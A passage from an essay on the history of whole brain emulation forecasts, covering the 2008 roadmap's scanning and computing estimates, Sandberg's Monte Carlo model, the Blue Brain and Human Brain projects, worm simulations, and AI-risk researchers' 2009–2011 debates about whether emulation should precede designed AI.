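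The poll is weak evidence. The roadmap names thirteen participants, including the economist Hanson and several philosophers. Nobody had emulated any brain at any level of detail, so even the neuroscientists were guessing. The poll still shaped what followed, because the level of detail an emulation requires determines what a scan has to record and how large the computer has to be.

### Getting from tissue to a working model

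For levels 4 to 6, the participants thought a scan would need a resolution of 5 nanometres within slices 50 nanometres thick. Scanning a human brain this way would produce about 1.4 × 10^21 image points, close to the number in Merkle's 1989 plan. A resolution of 5 nanometres in all three dimensions would have produced ten times as many.

The microscopes of 2008 were far too slow to image a whole human brain. One type shaved a thin layer off a block of tissue, photographed the fresh surface, and repeated. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that it would take about 2,000 years to image 10 cubic millimetres, and a human brain is 140,000 times larger. They preferred a machine from Harvard that collected the slices on a tape, so that researchers could keep them and photograph in full detail only the parts they needed. A thousand such machines, each cutting ten times faster than the existing one, could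 slice a human brain in three and a half years. A thousand microscopes with a thousand electron beams each could then photograph the most important tenth of it in just under four years.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) described a thousand-beam microscope as achievable within ten years, because chip manufacturers were paying for similar technology. This was too optimistic, since the largest model Zeiss was selling ten years later had 91 beams.

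The next step is to trace the neurons through the images. People did this by hand at one to two hours per cubic micrometre, so one person would need at least 160 billion years to trace a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expected software to take over, as Merkle had, but they considered automating the tracing a real research problem.

Sandberg and Bostrom were more worried about the step after tracing, when the images must be used to work out how strongly each synapse acts and how each cell responds. They called this the "hardest and currently least understood issue". Synapses that excite the next cell usually look different from those that inhibit it. But many synapses are "silent", meaning that they lack working receptors of a certain kind and pass on no signal until something activates them, and these look the same as active ones under an electron microscope. One possible solution was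 to stain each slice for one protein, photograph it, wash out the stain and repeat with another protein before using the electron microscope.

The roadmap also includes a test of whether images are enough, in which researchers would scan a piece of tissue whose function they already knew and try to recover that function from the scan alone. The 2024 fruit fly model does not quite pass this test, because its builders had to know the circuit's task in advance.

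Some of the numbers also have to change as the emulation runs. Without these changes, known as plasticity, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that an emulation would probably be severely confused and unable to form new memories. About 200 kinds of molecule take part in plasticity. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a model of each synapse with a handful of changing quantities would cover most of what researchers had observed, but they did not know whether it would be enough. An emulation would probably also lose its memory of the time just before the scan, since a scan records the brain's structure and not its activity. They considered this a minor loss, because people have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity stopped.

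"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" considered thirteen possible complications of this kind and judged most of them manageable. Some of these judgments now look optimistic. The roadmap rated it only "somewhat likely" that an emulation would have to include chemicals that drift between cells without passing through a synapse, yet such signals are part of the reason the worm's wiring diagram predicts its neural activity so badly.

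### The tables

For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much memory and processing power a human emulation would need, and in what year a million dollars would buy it. They used two trends for processing power. Supercomputers were getting ten times more powerful every 3.7 years, while an ordinary computer's power per dollar grew tenfold every 6.4 years. They put question marks for most entries at the two coarsest levels and the quantum level.

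| Level | Memory (terabytes) | Year | Processing (FLOP/s) | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | 50 | 2008 | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 8,000 | 2019 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Voltages and ion channels | 10,000 | 2019 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Small molecules | 10^6 | 2029 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7. Proteins | 10^7 | 2034 | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
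| 8. States of proteins | 10^8 | 2038 | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9. Locations of proteins | 10^9 | 2043 | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10. Single molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 2069 | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

The dates range from 2019 to 2087 even within the levels that most participants favoured. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough, but this holds only on the faster trend. For a project with a billion dollars, the memory dates could be 14 years earlier and the processing dates 11 to 19 years earlier.

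These are the earliest years in which computers would stop being an obstacle, not forecasts of emulation itself. The roadmap gives no such dates for scanning or for interpreting the scans. Computers improve because a mass market pays for them, but only a few researchers were working on how to infer a synapse's properties from an image, so there was no trend to extend.

The memory calculation for level 4 goes as follows. A human brain has about 10^15 connections. Each needs 4 bytes to record which cells it joins and 4 more for its current state, which makes 8 × 10^15 bytes, or 8,000 terabytes. If a million dollars bought about 50 terabytes in 2008, it had to buy 160 times as much. Memory per dollar was growing tenfold every 4.8 years, so the wait is

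4.8 × log₁₀(160) ≈ 10.6 years

and the date is 2019.

An emulation has to store all this. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a model with as many neurons and connections as a human brain on 27 ordinary processors, by generating random connections as they were needed and then discarding them. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. This method works for a generic network, but a particular person's connections are not random, so they can't be generated as needed.

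### What a million dollars bought

The starting figure of 50 terabytes per million dollars does not appear in the roadmap. An appendix graphs memory prices but does not state the price used. Working backwards from the table's dates gives between about 40 and 60 terabytes per million dollars, which is consistent with retail prices at the time. DigiPen's *Cost Comparisons* lists main memory at about $20 per gigabyte in April 2008, or about 50 terabytes per million dollars.

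Memory had cost $70 per gigabyte only about four months earlier, but starting from that price would have moved the date to 2021, so the starting figure hardly matters. The forecast failed on the growth rate, which matters a great deal. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, the price of memory fell tenfold about every five years from 1957 to 2020, but since 2010 it had been falling so slowly that a tenfold drop would take 14 years or more. At the slower rate, a million dollars bought roughly 300 terabytes in 2019, less than a twentieth of the 8,000 terabytes that level 4 needs, and would not buy the full amount until about 2039.

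Since then the price of RAM has gone up. Battlepenguin's *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* (2026), a blog post with dated receipts, records 32 gigabytes at $86 in September 2025 and $370 in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *One year into the AI-induced RAM apocalypse* (2026) found another 32-gigabyte kit whose price rose from $90 to $459 within a year. At these prices a million dollars buys 70 to 90 terabytes, not much more than in April 2008. Consumer Reports quotes the computer scientist Daniel Lemire as writing that "we just undid about 20 years of progress". The main cause is demand from AI companies, so the success of AI has made the memory needed for emulation more expensive.

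Disk storage would have met the target easily. HumanProgress' *Vastly Cheaper Computation* gives the price of an 8-terabyte drive in late 2018 as $199, so a million dollars bought about 40,000 terabytes. But a level 4 emulation has to update its state a thousand times a second, and disks are much too slow for that.

The processing dates are harder to check, partly because the supercomputer column seems to contain two errors. For level 4, the roadmap lists 10^15 connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. The column also starts from the full power of Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that passed 10^15 FLOP/s in May 2008. Elsewhere, the roadmap puts Roadrunner's cost at about $100 million, so the column shows what $100 million would buy. With a budget of $1 million, the same trend gives about 2026 for 10^18 and 2030 for 10^19.

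The date of 2019 was nearly right for very expensive machines but too early for a million-dollar one. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge that cost about $600 million, passed 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022. According to HumanProgress, a billion FLOP/s cost three cents in late 2017, so a million dollars bought about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a thirtieth of what the table requires. A million dollars buys no more today. The RTX 5090 graphics card performs about 10^14 FLOP/s and, according to Consumer Reports, regularly sells for nearly $5,000, so a million dollars buys 200 of them, or 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Together they have 6.4 terabytes of onboard memory, less than a thousandth of what a level 4 emulation needs.

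This is still several times better than the ordinary computer trend, which gives about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 2026. Graphics chips account for the difference. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in a footnote that such chips might improve their estimates by several orders of magnitude if an emulation could use them.

Governments and large companies could pay for the memory to emulate a brain, but they have no scan to load and don't know what numbers to put in it, so the missed dates do not explain why nobody has done it. At September 2025 prices, 8,000 terabytes of memory would have cost about $22 million, and at the price of the $459 kit it costs about $115 million.

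### Sandberg's 100,000 scenarios

The roadmap left open which part of the work would finish last, but suggested that the order would affect how much warning people got. If computing power came last, researchers would emulate mice and then monkeys while they waited for larger machines, and society would have time to adapt. If the neuroscience came last, powerful computers would already be available, and a breakthrough could lead from simple animals to humans quite suddenly. Money would help less in that case, because scientific understanding is harder to buy than equipment such as microscopes.

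In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to assign probabilities to these possibilities. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each unknown quantity from a range of plausible values, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Sandberg's model had four conditions for a human emulation: enough computing power for the required level of detail, a project with the budget to buy it, a technology that can scan a whole brain at that level, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model.

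In each run, the program drew a level of detail centred on the detailed electrophysiology that the workshop had favoured, and a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars. It then drew a curve for the future price of computing and found the year in which the budget would buy enough. Serious work on scanning would start at some point in the next 30 years and typically take about a decade, like the Human Genome Project. The neuroscience would start at the same time, but with a much wider spread of possible durations. The emulation arrives when everything is ready:

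T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Suppose the work starts in 2030, scanning takes 12 years, the neuroscience takes 25, and the computer becomes affordable in 2060. The scan is ready in 2042 and the neuroscience in 2055, but the emulation can't start until the computer is affordable in 2060.

Across 100,000 runs, the median date for the first emulation was 2064, counting only runs in which one arrived. A quarter of those runs produced an emulation by 2053 and three quarters by 2080. The chance of an emulation before 2040 was 2.4%. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

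In 20% of the runs, computing power levelled off before it was sufficient, and emulation never arrived. The dates above exclude these runs. With them included, the chance of an emulation is 40% by 2064 and 60% by 2080. These figures are still too high as overall probabilities, because Sandberg assumed that the neuroscience problem has a solution. He thought nobody could estimate the chance that it does not.

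The results also depend heavily on how computing power grows. The main version uses S-shaped curves, which rise quickly and then flatten, fitted to one set of historical data. Appendices repeat the analysis with an older data set from the economist William Nordhaus, and with exponential growth.

| Growth of computing power | Runs where hardware never suffices | Median date of the rest | Middle half | What usually came last |
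|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, main data | 20% | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Hardware (56%) |
| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 51% | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Neuroscience (51%) |
| Exponential | none | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Hardware |

More than half of the runs in the Nordhaus version never produce an emulation, and only about a quarter produce one by 2059, so its median, which is five years earlier, makes it look more optimistic than it is. The exponential version gives the latest dates even though it has no ceiling on computing power, because the fitted curve follows the slow average growth of the past century and misses the faster growth after 2000. Sandberg wrote that these alternatives did not change his conclusions drastically. Emulation does remain unlikely before 2040, but the median moves by half a century and the main bottleneck changes.

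The curves are very loosely constrained. In the main version, the middle 90% of scenarios for computing power per dollar in 2100 span a factor of more than 10^37. The other inputs are based on even less data. Scanning rarely comes last, largely because Sandberg assumed that work on it would start within 30 years and take about ten. He explained that people will not know which past projects the neuroscience resembles until they have done much of it. He called the inputs "the author's own guesses" and advised readers to be very skeptical of the predictions.

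The model is therefore most useful for seeing what follows from a set of guesses. One result supports the roadmap's warning about sudden arrival. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, computers have had extra years to improve, and in some runs a million dollars would pay for billions of emulations as soon as the first one worked. Hanson and Shulman had argued about what a project could do with a year's lead, and in such a case it could start that year with an enormous workforce. When hardware comes last, a million dollars buys one emulation at most, and running it may take far more power than a biological brain uses, in some runs more than the world's electricity production.

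The model has no variable for AI, even though AI could affect when the research starts and how fast it moves. Sandberg and Bostrom had written in 2008 that human-level AI would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for building emulations, though a powerful AI might help neuroscientists finish much sooner.

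## Brain simulation projects and their promises, 2005 to 2023

Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation research could begin with worms and snails, but the best-funded brain simulation projects began with rats. The leader of those projects promised to simulate a human brain within about a decade.

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project with IBM in 2005. His first target was a neocortical column, a cylinder of the brain's outer layer about half a millimetre across and 1.5 millimetres deep. He thought evolution had enlarged the cortex mainly by repeating this unit, so a good model of one column would be a big step towards a model of the whole.

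### Markram's dates

Markram was cautious at first. Boston University's *Mind over matter* quotes him as saying that a software replica of the human brain "may not be completed in our lifetime". He was much bolder by July 2009, when he told the audience of his TED talk, *A brain in a supercomputer*, "We can do it within 10 years", and offered to send a hologram to speak at TED when it was done (Markram, 2009).

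In between, his team had got a column of 10,000 simulated neurons to run. In 2008 they gave it a simulated electrical pulse, and activity spread between the layers and oscillated as it does in slices of living tissue, although nobody had programmed that pattern. This suggested that the parts worked together, but it was little help in predicting when anyone could model a human brain, which has almost nine million times as many neurons and a far wider range of activity.

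Markram (2012) published a schedule in Scientific American that projected a simulation of a complete rodent brain in 2014 and of a complete human brain in 2023. He wrote that a supercomputer performing 10^15 operations per second would be enough for a rat brain, and one performing 10^18, which he expected around 2020, would be enough for a human brain. The faster machine arrived two years late, but there was no human brain model to run on it.

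Critics had told Markram that nobody could measure the brain's 100 trillion synapses. He agreed, and said his team would instead work out the rules by which a growing brain arranges and connects its cells, then have a computer generate the connections from those rules. The resulting model would represent a typical brain rather than a particular person's, so it would not have been an emulation even if everything had worked.

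### The Human Brain Project and the 2014 protest

In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's proposal for the Human Brain Project as one of two research "flagships", each advertised as worth €1 billion over ten years. The project started that October. Frégnac and Laurent explained in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014) that the Commission would provide only about €430 million, and scientists across Europe would have to raise most of the rest from other sources. The project eventually received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023).

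Many neuroscientists doubted the goal from the start. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved, told the magazine it was unclear whether the project would have won the money without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the competition rewarded ambition, so Markram's dates are poor evidence of what well-informed people expected.

In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the project's executive committee cut its cognitive neuroscience research, and 18 laboratories left. On 7 July critics sent the Commission the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They complained of an "overly narrow approach" and poor governance, asked for a careful review, and pledged to boycott the partner projects if the Commission did not act. The letter had 156 signatures when it went out, according to Science|Business'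 *Brainstorm*, and more than 750 by September. Markram replied that every big science project had faced a rebellion.

Yves Frégnac, who had joined the project, and Gilles Laurent, who had signed the letter, objected that a large simulation is of little use unless data constrain it and it has a hypothesis to test. The project had no such hypotheses and no detailed map of the connections between neurons. Its supporters often pointed out that biologists had also criticised the Human Genome Project before it succeeded. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technological obstacles. The same is true of scanning a brain, but not of turning the data into a working model.

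The critics largely won. In March 2015 the Commission's reviewers urged the project to "avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations", according to The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*. Scientific American reported that all but two of the 27 members of a separate mediation committee agreed with the critics on almost every point. The World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015) quotes the committee calling the project "overly ambitious in relation to the simulation of the whole human brain". The board had already voted to replace the three-person executive committee. From then on the project put more effort into shared databases and software, and simulating a human brain by 2023 was no longer a serious target.

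### A third of a cubic millimetre of rat

Blue Brain published its most important result in October 2015. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) described a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from a two-week-old rat, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses.

The team recorded and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. About 2,000 were stained well enough for experts to classify, and the team traced 1,009 of those in three dimensions. They sorted the shapes into 55 types, made many slightly varied copies of each, and placed the copies in a virtual block of tissue at the densities found in real cortex. The computer marked a possible synapse wherever the branches of two cells came close, then kept only enough of these to match measured figures, such as how many synapses usually join two connected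 cells. The team then gave each cell and synapse electrical properties typical of its type.

Without adjustments to its settings, the model reproduced the results of a range of experiments that the team had not used to build it. This supports Markram's claim that some missing measurements can be inferred from others. But the team had no wiring map of an actual piece of tissue to copy, and the model lacked long-term plasticity, so it could not learn. It also covered only about 1/6,500 of a rat's brain, a year after the date Markram had given for a complete one.

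Other groups had already simulated many more neurons. In 2009 Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM announced a simulation with 1.6 billion neurons, which it compared to the cortex of a cat. Markram publicly objected that the simulation reduced each neuron to a single point with none of a real cell's structure. He was right that the number of simulated neurons is a poor measure of how close anyone is to simulating a brain, but his own schedule also measured progress from column to rodent to human mostly by size.

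### How the two projects ended

The Blue Brain Project closed in 2024. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* lists a reference model of the whole mouse brain among the final products, with simplified models for the less familiar regions. It describes these models as averages and "not exact digital twins of a specific brain". The project's *Press Resources* counts 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses modelled. On a generous reading, Markram's rodent brain was finished ten years late. Neuroscientists can use it to test ideas, but nobody has shown that it can do what a mouse does.

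The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain. Frégnac said in Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain". Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist who had left after signing the protest letter, said ten years of work should have produced a conceptual breakthrough. The project did produce a detailed atlas of the human brain and EBRAINS, an online collection of data and simulation tools.

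The expert panel that evaluated the project for the Commission was much more positive. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) thought brain simulation was probably among the project's most successful activities. They singled out models that combine a patient's brain scans with equations for the average activity of whole brain regions. Surgeons were testing these models in a trial with 356 epilepsy patients. The models are far coarser than the cell-by-cell simulation Markram had promised, and the panel wrote that work on connecting the microscopic scale to behavior was "still in its early phase".

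The panel and the critics reached different verdicts mainly because they applied different standards. The panel took the project's objective to be a research infrastructure, and most of the performance targets the project exceeded concerned how many institutions used it. The critics judged the project by the goal that had made it famous, and that goal clearly failed as a forecast.

The panel's findings also bear on the expectation that brain research would lead to brain-inspired AI. The original proposal did not mention AI, which researchers added later. The panel praised the project's brain-like computer chips but found the work on AI "quite fragmented", with little direct impact on the applications first foreseen. So one of the largest brain simulation efforts ever funded contributed little to the rapid progress in AI during those years.

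### Three attempts at a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a better test of the path to emulation than a rat, because it rules out two common excuses for failure: a missing wiring diagram and too little computing power. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986. It has 302 neurons, and Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

OpenWorm, an open-source project run mostly by volunteers, set out in 2011 to simulate the whole worm. It combined the wiring with models of ion channels and a simulated body. In its best-known demonstration, in 2014, co-founder Timothy Busbice used the worm's wiring to control a small Lego robot. The robot drove forward and backed away from obstacles, and some reporters wrote that a worm's mind had been uploaded. Busbice's program added up the signals reaching each neuron, used the number of synapses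 as the strength of a connection, and made every neuron fire at the same threshold. A robot that can only drive forward, reverse or turn will look somewhat wormlike under many settings, so its behavior was very weak evidence of an upload.

David Dalrymple, then a graduate student at Harvard, planned to get the missing information by using light to switch individual neurons on and off in living worms while recording how the others responded. He would then build the model from those measurements. On LessWrong in 2011, he predicted that he would finish in two or three years and wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. He also admitted that, as a follower of Kurzweil, he tended to give dates that were too early.

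Dalrymple moved on to other work within a few years, and the problem was still open in 2020, so his prediction was wrong. He had, however, identified what was missing. Randi and colleagues published much the same kind of experiment in 2023, about twelve years after his forecast.

The most detailed attempt so far to simulate the worm C. elegans is BAAIWorm, which a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in December 2024. The team modelled 136 of the worm's neurons, dividing each into many compartments. They adjusted the connection strengths until pairs of neurons became active together about as often as in recordings from living worms. Then they attached the network to a virtual body in simulated fluid, and the body zigzagged towards food as real worms do.

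This is an advance, because the model's senses, neurons and muscles affect each other in a continuous loop. But the team also trained the links between the motor neurons and the muscles to produce the right movement. Trained links can make up for mistakes in the network behind them, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom did not accept correct output alone as emulation. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) judges the behavior of both OpenWorm and BAAIWorm to be limited and often inaccurate.

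### Why the wiring diagram was not enough

A simple model of a worm's nervous system has one equation for each neuron:

τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(Vⱼ − θⱼ) + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ (Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

Here Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i relative to its resting level, and τᵢ is how slowly that voltage changes. The first sum adds up the signals from chemical synapses. The weight wᵢⱼ is positive if neuron j excites neuron i and negative if j inhibits i, and f describes how much signal neuron j sends once its voltage approaches a threshold θⱼ. The second sum covers electrical junctions, which pass current directly between cells. Iᵢ is input from the senses.

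The wiring diagram shows which of the w's and g's are nonzero, but not their values or any of the other numbers. A 2011 count of the wiring by Lav Varshney and colleagues covers 279 neurons, with about 2,200 chemical connections and 500 electrical ones. With a τ and a θ for each neuron, even this crude model has more than 3,000 unknown numbers.

The most basic gap is the sign of each connection, meaning whether it excites or inhibits. When an attractive smell fades, a neuron called AWC releases the chemical glutamate onto two of its neighbours. It excites one, AIB, and inhibits the other, AIY, because the two cells have different receptors for glutamate. An electron microscope shows that both connections are synapses, but not which one excites and which one inhibits. A modeller who gets one of these signs wrong may build a simulated worm that reacts wrongly to the smell.

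Modellers can guess the strength of a connection from the number or size of its synapses, as Busbice did, but a few synapses with many receptors can have more effect than many synapses with few receptors. Randi and colleagues got poor predictions from the wiring, which suggests that such guesses do not work well.

The equation also assumes that all neurons respond in the same general way and differ only in speed and threshold. In 2018 Cornelia Bargmann's laboratory found that one of the worm's neurons, AWA, fires sharp electrical spikes like those of neurons in larger animals. Biologists had long believed that none of the worm's neurons did this. The map had shown AWA's shape and connections for 32 years, but it does not show the ion channels on which the spikes depend.

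Neurons also release chemicals that spread beyond their synapses, and the equation has no term for these. A worm on food alternates between roaming and staying in one place, often for minutes at a time. Serotonin makes it more likely to stay, and a small protein called PDF makes it more likely to roam. The wiring is the same in both states, so a modeller also needs to know which cells release each chemical, which cells respond and how.

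Finally, the weights change as the worm learns. For example, a worm made ill by harmful bacteria will later avoid their smell. To include this, a model needs additional rules for how each weight changes with experience. It also needs the right starting values. The 1986 diagram cannot supply these even in principle, because biologists pieced it together from several worms, so a model based on it would not have any individual worm's memories.

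The diagram has still been very useful. In the 1980s Martin Chalfie and colleagues used it to choose which neurons to destroy with a laser, and worked out how the worm backs away from a touch. They needed experiments on living worms to learn what the connections did.

### What the worm says about Hanson's premise

Work on the worm partly supports Hanson's premise that good models of brain cells are easy to obtain. BAAIWorm has detailed equations for each neuron, but finding the right values for them has been very hard, even in an animal this small.

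The worm may be harder than other animals in this respect. Biologists sort its 302 neurons into 118 types, so what they learn about one cell rarely applies to many others. The crude model above has about twelve unknown numbers for every neuron. Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fruit fly's visual system had one for every 62 neurons, because it treated cells of the same type as alike. The worm's neurons are also hard to record. Schons reports that the best recordings cover about half the neurons of a worm that is held still, and less than a third when it can crawl, because its head swings too fast for the software to follow. Researchers have recorded about 80% of the roughly 100,000 neurons in young zebrafish.

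Defenders of emulation also point out that hardly anyone was paid to emulate the worm. Schons calls OpenWorm and BAAIWorm remarkable achievements for their limited funding. OpenWorm raised about $120,000 in a public appeal in 2014, and the Human Brain Project received roughly five thousand times as much. Dalrymple's project was largely the work of one person. Many laboratories study the worm, but mostly to answer questions about genes, development or particular behaviors, and few would have gained anything by measuring every connection between its neurons.

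This is a good defence of the claim that a worm emulation is possible, since forty years without one would be much more discouraging if a large, well-funded team had been trying. It is a weaker defence of the forecasts, which also depended on somebody paying for the work. It is also unclear whether more money would have helped much before about 2013, when researchers first published simultaneous recordings of most of the neurons in a worm's head. By then the Commission had already committed its money to simulating a human brain.

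## What AI-risk researchers expected and hoped for, 2009 to 2018

While Markram was promising a simulated human brain by 2023, people who worried about advanced AI were debating whether to speed up the development of brain emulation. Most of those who discussed it wanted emulation to arrive before designed AI. Far fewer expected that to happen, and many doubted that this preference was a reason to fund brain research.

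### How many people expected emulation first

The most direct evidence of what researchers expected is a small poll from January 2011, taken at a conference on machine intelligence that Bostrom's institute held in Oxford. Participants were asked how similar the first human-level machine intelligence would be to a human brain. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported that 8 of the 32 people who answered chose emulation, 12 a machine substantially inspired by biology, and 12 a completely artificial one.

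A quarter is a sizeable minority, but the sample may not have been representative, because the hosts had written the emulation roadmap, the audience had chosen to come, and only about 41% of them returned the form. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the result was statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and told readers to take the survey with "a large grain of salt". They had also asked respondents for a milestone that would mean human-level machine intelligence was within five years. Eight of the 24 answers mentioned emulation, usually of a monkey or another mammal, so perhaps a quarter to a third of respondents took this route seriously.

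In a larger survey from 2012 and 2013, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute the most to human-level machine intelligence, and people could choose as many as they liked. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the groups surveyed gave very similar answers except about emulation. Among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% chose it, while none of the 100 most cited authors in AI did.

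Only 29 of those 100 authors replied, against 72 of the conference participants. With 29 replies, a zero is still quite possible if up to a tenth of the whole group favoured emulation, but chance cannot explain so wide a gap between the two groups. The conferences were in Oxford, and one was about the risks of AI, so many participants probably knew the roadmap. The most cited authors knew more about AI but had less reason to have thought about brain scanning. Their view of emulation has held up better, though that doesn't show they had studied the idea.

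Ticking emulation was also a weaker claim than forecasting that it would come first, since someone could have ticked it because they expected attempts at emulation to teach AI researchers how brains work. The 46% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of that group who expected emulation first. Support was about half as high in the 2011 poll, where the question was directly about the first machine. Even among the people most interested in the idea, only a minority expected emulation to come first.

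### Why so many hoped for it

The hope was much more common than the expectation, as Salamon's poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit had shown. Salamon gave the reasons in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. She thought that most ways of rearranging the world on a large scale would kill people, and that the values an AI might have ranged far more widely than those of animals. Building a powerful AI that left human arrangements intact would take great precision. An emulation of a known person would at least start with that person's values. She acknowledged that this had downsides, which she illustrated with a picture of soldiers marching.

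Salamon's second reason was that fast emulations would provide more time to think about safety. She noted that the United States had been about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building the atomic bomb. If a project with a similar lead built emulations that ran a thousand times faster than people, the emulations would have four thousand years to think about safety.

Emulations would also keep up with AI experiments more easily. A 90-day training run would seem to last about 250 years to researchers who think a thousand times faster than we do. Salamon connected this with Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If emulations sped up along with their computers, the computers would never seem to them to get any faster, and the minimum IQ would stop dropping from their point of view.

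Both arguments depend on the project having plenty of computing power to spare, as Salamon said. Many people at the time expected computers to be ready well before the neuroscience was. But in the main version of Sandberg's 2014 model, hardware was the last requirement to be met in most runs. In those runs, there was barely enough computing power for the first emulation, let alone enough to run it a thousand times faster than a person, so its makers would get no more years of work out of their lead than the calendar years it lasted.

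Another argument was that emulations would be easier to supervise. Their makers could test copies before trusting them, as Shulman had suggested in 2008, and could also give each copy a narrow role in a larger organisation, planning much of this in advance. Salamon compared the result to a panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard can watch every inmate, and acknowledged that moral objections might prevent it. Even then, she expected some benefit, because people who had already lived through one enormous technological change and could look forward to very long lives might take the next risk more seriously.

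### Why uploads might not stay human

Salamon did not think a world of emulations would last. Like Shulman, she expected emulations to build an AGI themselves unless they agreed to stop. She thought emulation would "probably" improve the odds of a good outcome, and presented it as a starting point for dealing with AI rather than a way of avoiding it.

The emulations might also change themselves before they got that far. Salamon compared the brain's design to spaghetti code, a program too tangled to modify cleanly. Evolution had improved brains without understanding them, however, and emulations could do the same by trying many small variations and copying whichever worked best. But a test of ability does not protect traits it does not measure. A change that made a copy a better engineer could also make her less kind, and if nobody understood the change, nobody would know to check. People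 in this field call this gradual shift value drift.

Eth replied that emulations would want to avoid becoming people they did not want to be, and that they could go slowly, giving each improved generation time to study the next change before making it. Going slowly is reasonable for a single careful project, but it only works if everyone who can modify emulations agrees to wait. The earliest volunteers might not be especially careful people. They would have to accept a scan that destroyed the brain and might not work, and anyone who then experimented on herself would have to be comfortable creating many damaged copies.

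Salamon also mentioned Shulman's safeguard of going back to a saved copy, but added that Big Brother could use it to keep people's goals from changing. In a 2010 paper on "superorganisms", Shulman extended his 2008 argument about united copies, comparing them to the cells of a body, each willing to be deleted for the good of the rest. A clan like this would suffer little value drift, which would be good or bad depending on whose copies they were.

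Competition could also alter values without anyone editing a brain. Eth expected people to choose ethical candidates for the first uploads, partly because the public would argue about who they should be. He admitted that market forces would probably override this choice if the wage competition in Hanson's scenario began, since employers would want profitable workers. Such workers might be rational, patient and good at avoiding mistakes, which would help them build AI safely, but their employers would also face more pressure to cut corners.

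### The 2011 workshop

After its 2011 summit, the Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop on whether to accelerate whole brain emulation (WBE). Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, wrote the report. The participants estimated that humanity had roughly a 14% chance of what they called a win if designed AI came first. Even so, their best guess was that "humanity should not accelerate WBE-related tech".

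They gave two main reasons. The first was that much of the research needed for emulation would also help in building brain-inspired AI, which they expected to be dangerous. The second, which they used as a tiebreaker, was that work on emulation would if anything bring superintelligence sooner. They thought having less time to prepare made a good outcome less likely.

A reader in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* asked whether the tiebreaker was also an argument against speeding up designed AI, and was told that it was. Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended more generally that people speed up safety research relative to research on making AI more capable. The same reader doubted that this was easy even within safety research. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because he thought it would help the builders of unsafe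 AI just as much. He preferred to wait for emulation or some way of making people more intelligent.

Another commenter objected that waiting for emulations would only postpone the race between safe and unsafe AI. Once emulations existed, fast-thinking researchers would work on both, and the careful ones would still have to finish first. If AI was easy to build, the commenter argued, people might not survive long enough to see emulations anyway. If it was very hard, emulations would probably arrive in time, and the question would be who controlled them.

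The first reader answered that a race to control emulation would be fairer than the existing one, where the careful side had the harder problem and so needed a large advantage. The winner would also have no urgent reason to build an AI, since a population of fast emulations would already give them most of what they wanted. The other replied, "No strong reason but natural stupidity". He thought researchers should develop enough theory beforehand to make a deliberate delay respectable.

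The disagreement had practical implications for safety researchers. One side implied that they should hold back and hope for emulation, which did not arrive in time to help anyone who waited. The other implied that they should work on AI directly because they could not count on emulation.

### One dangerous transition or two

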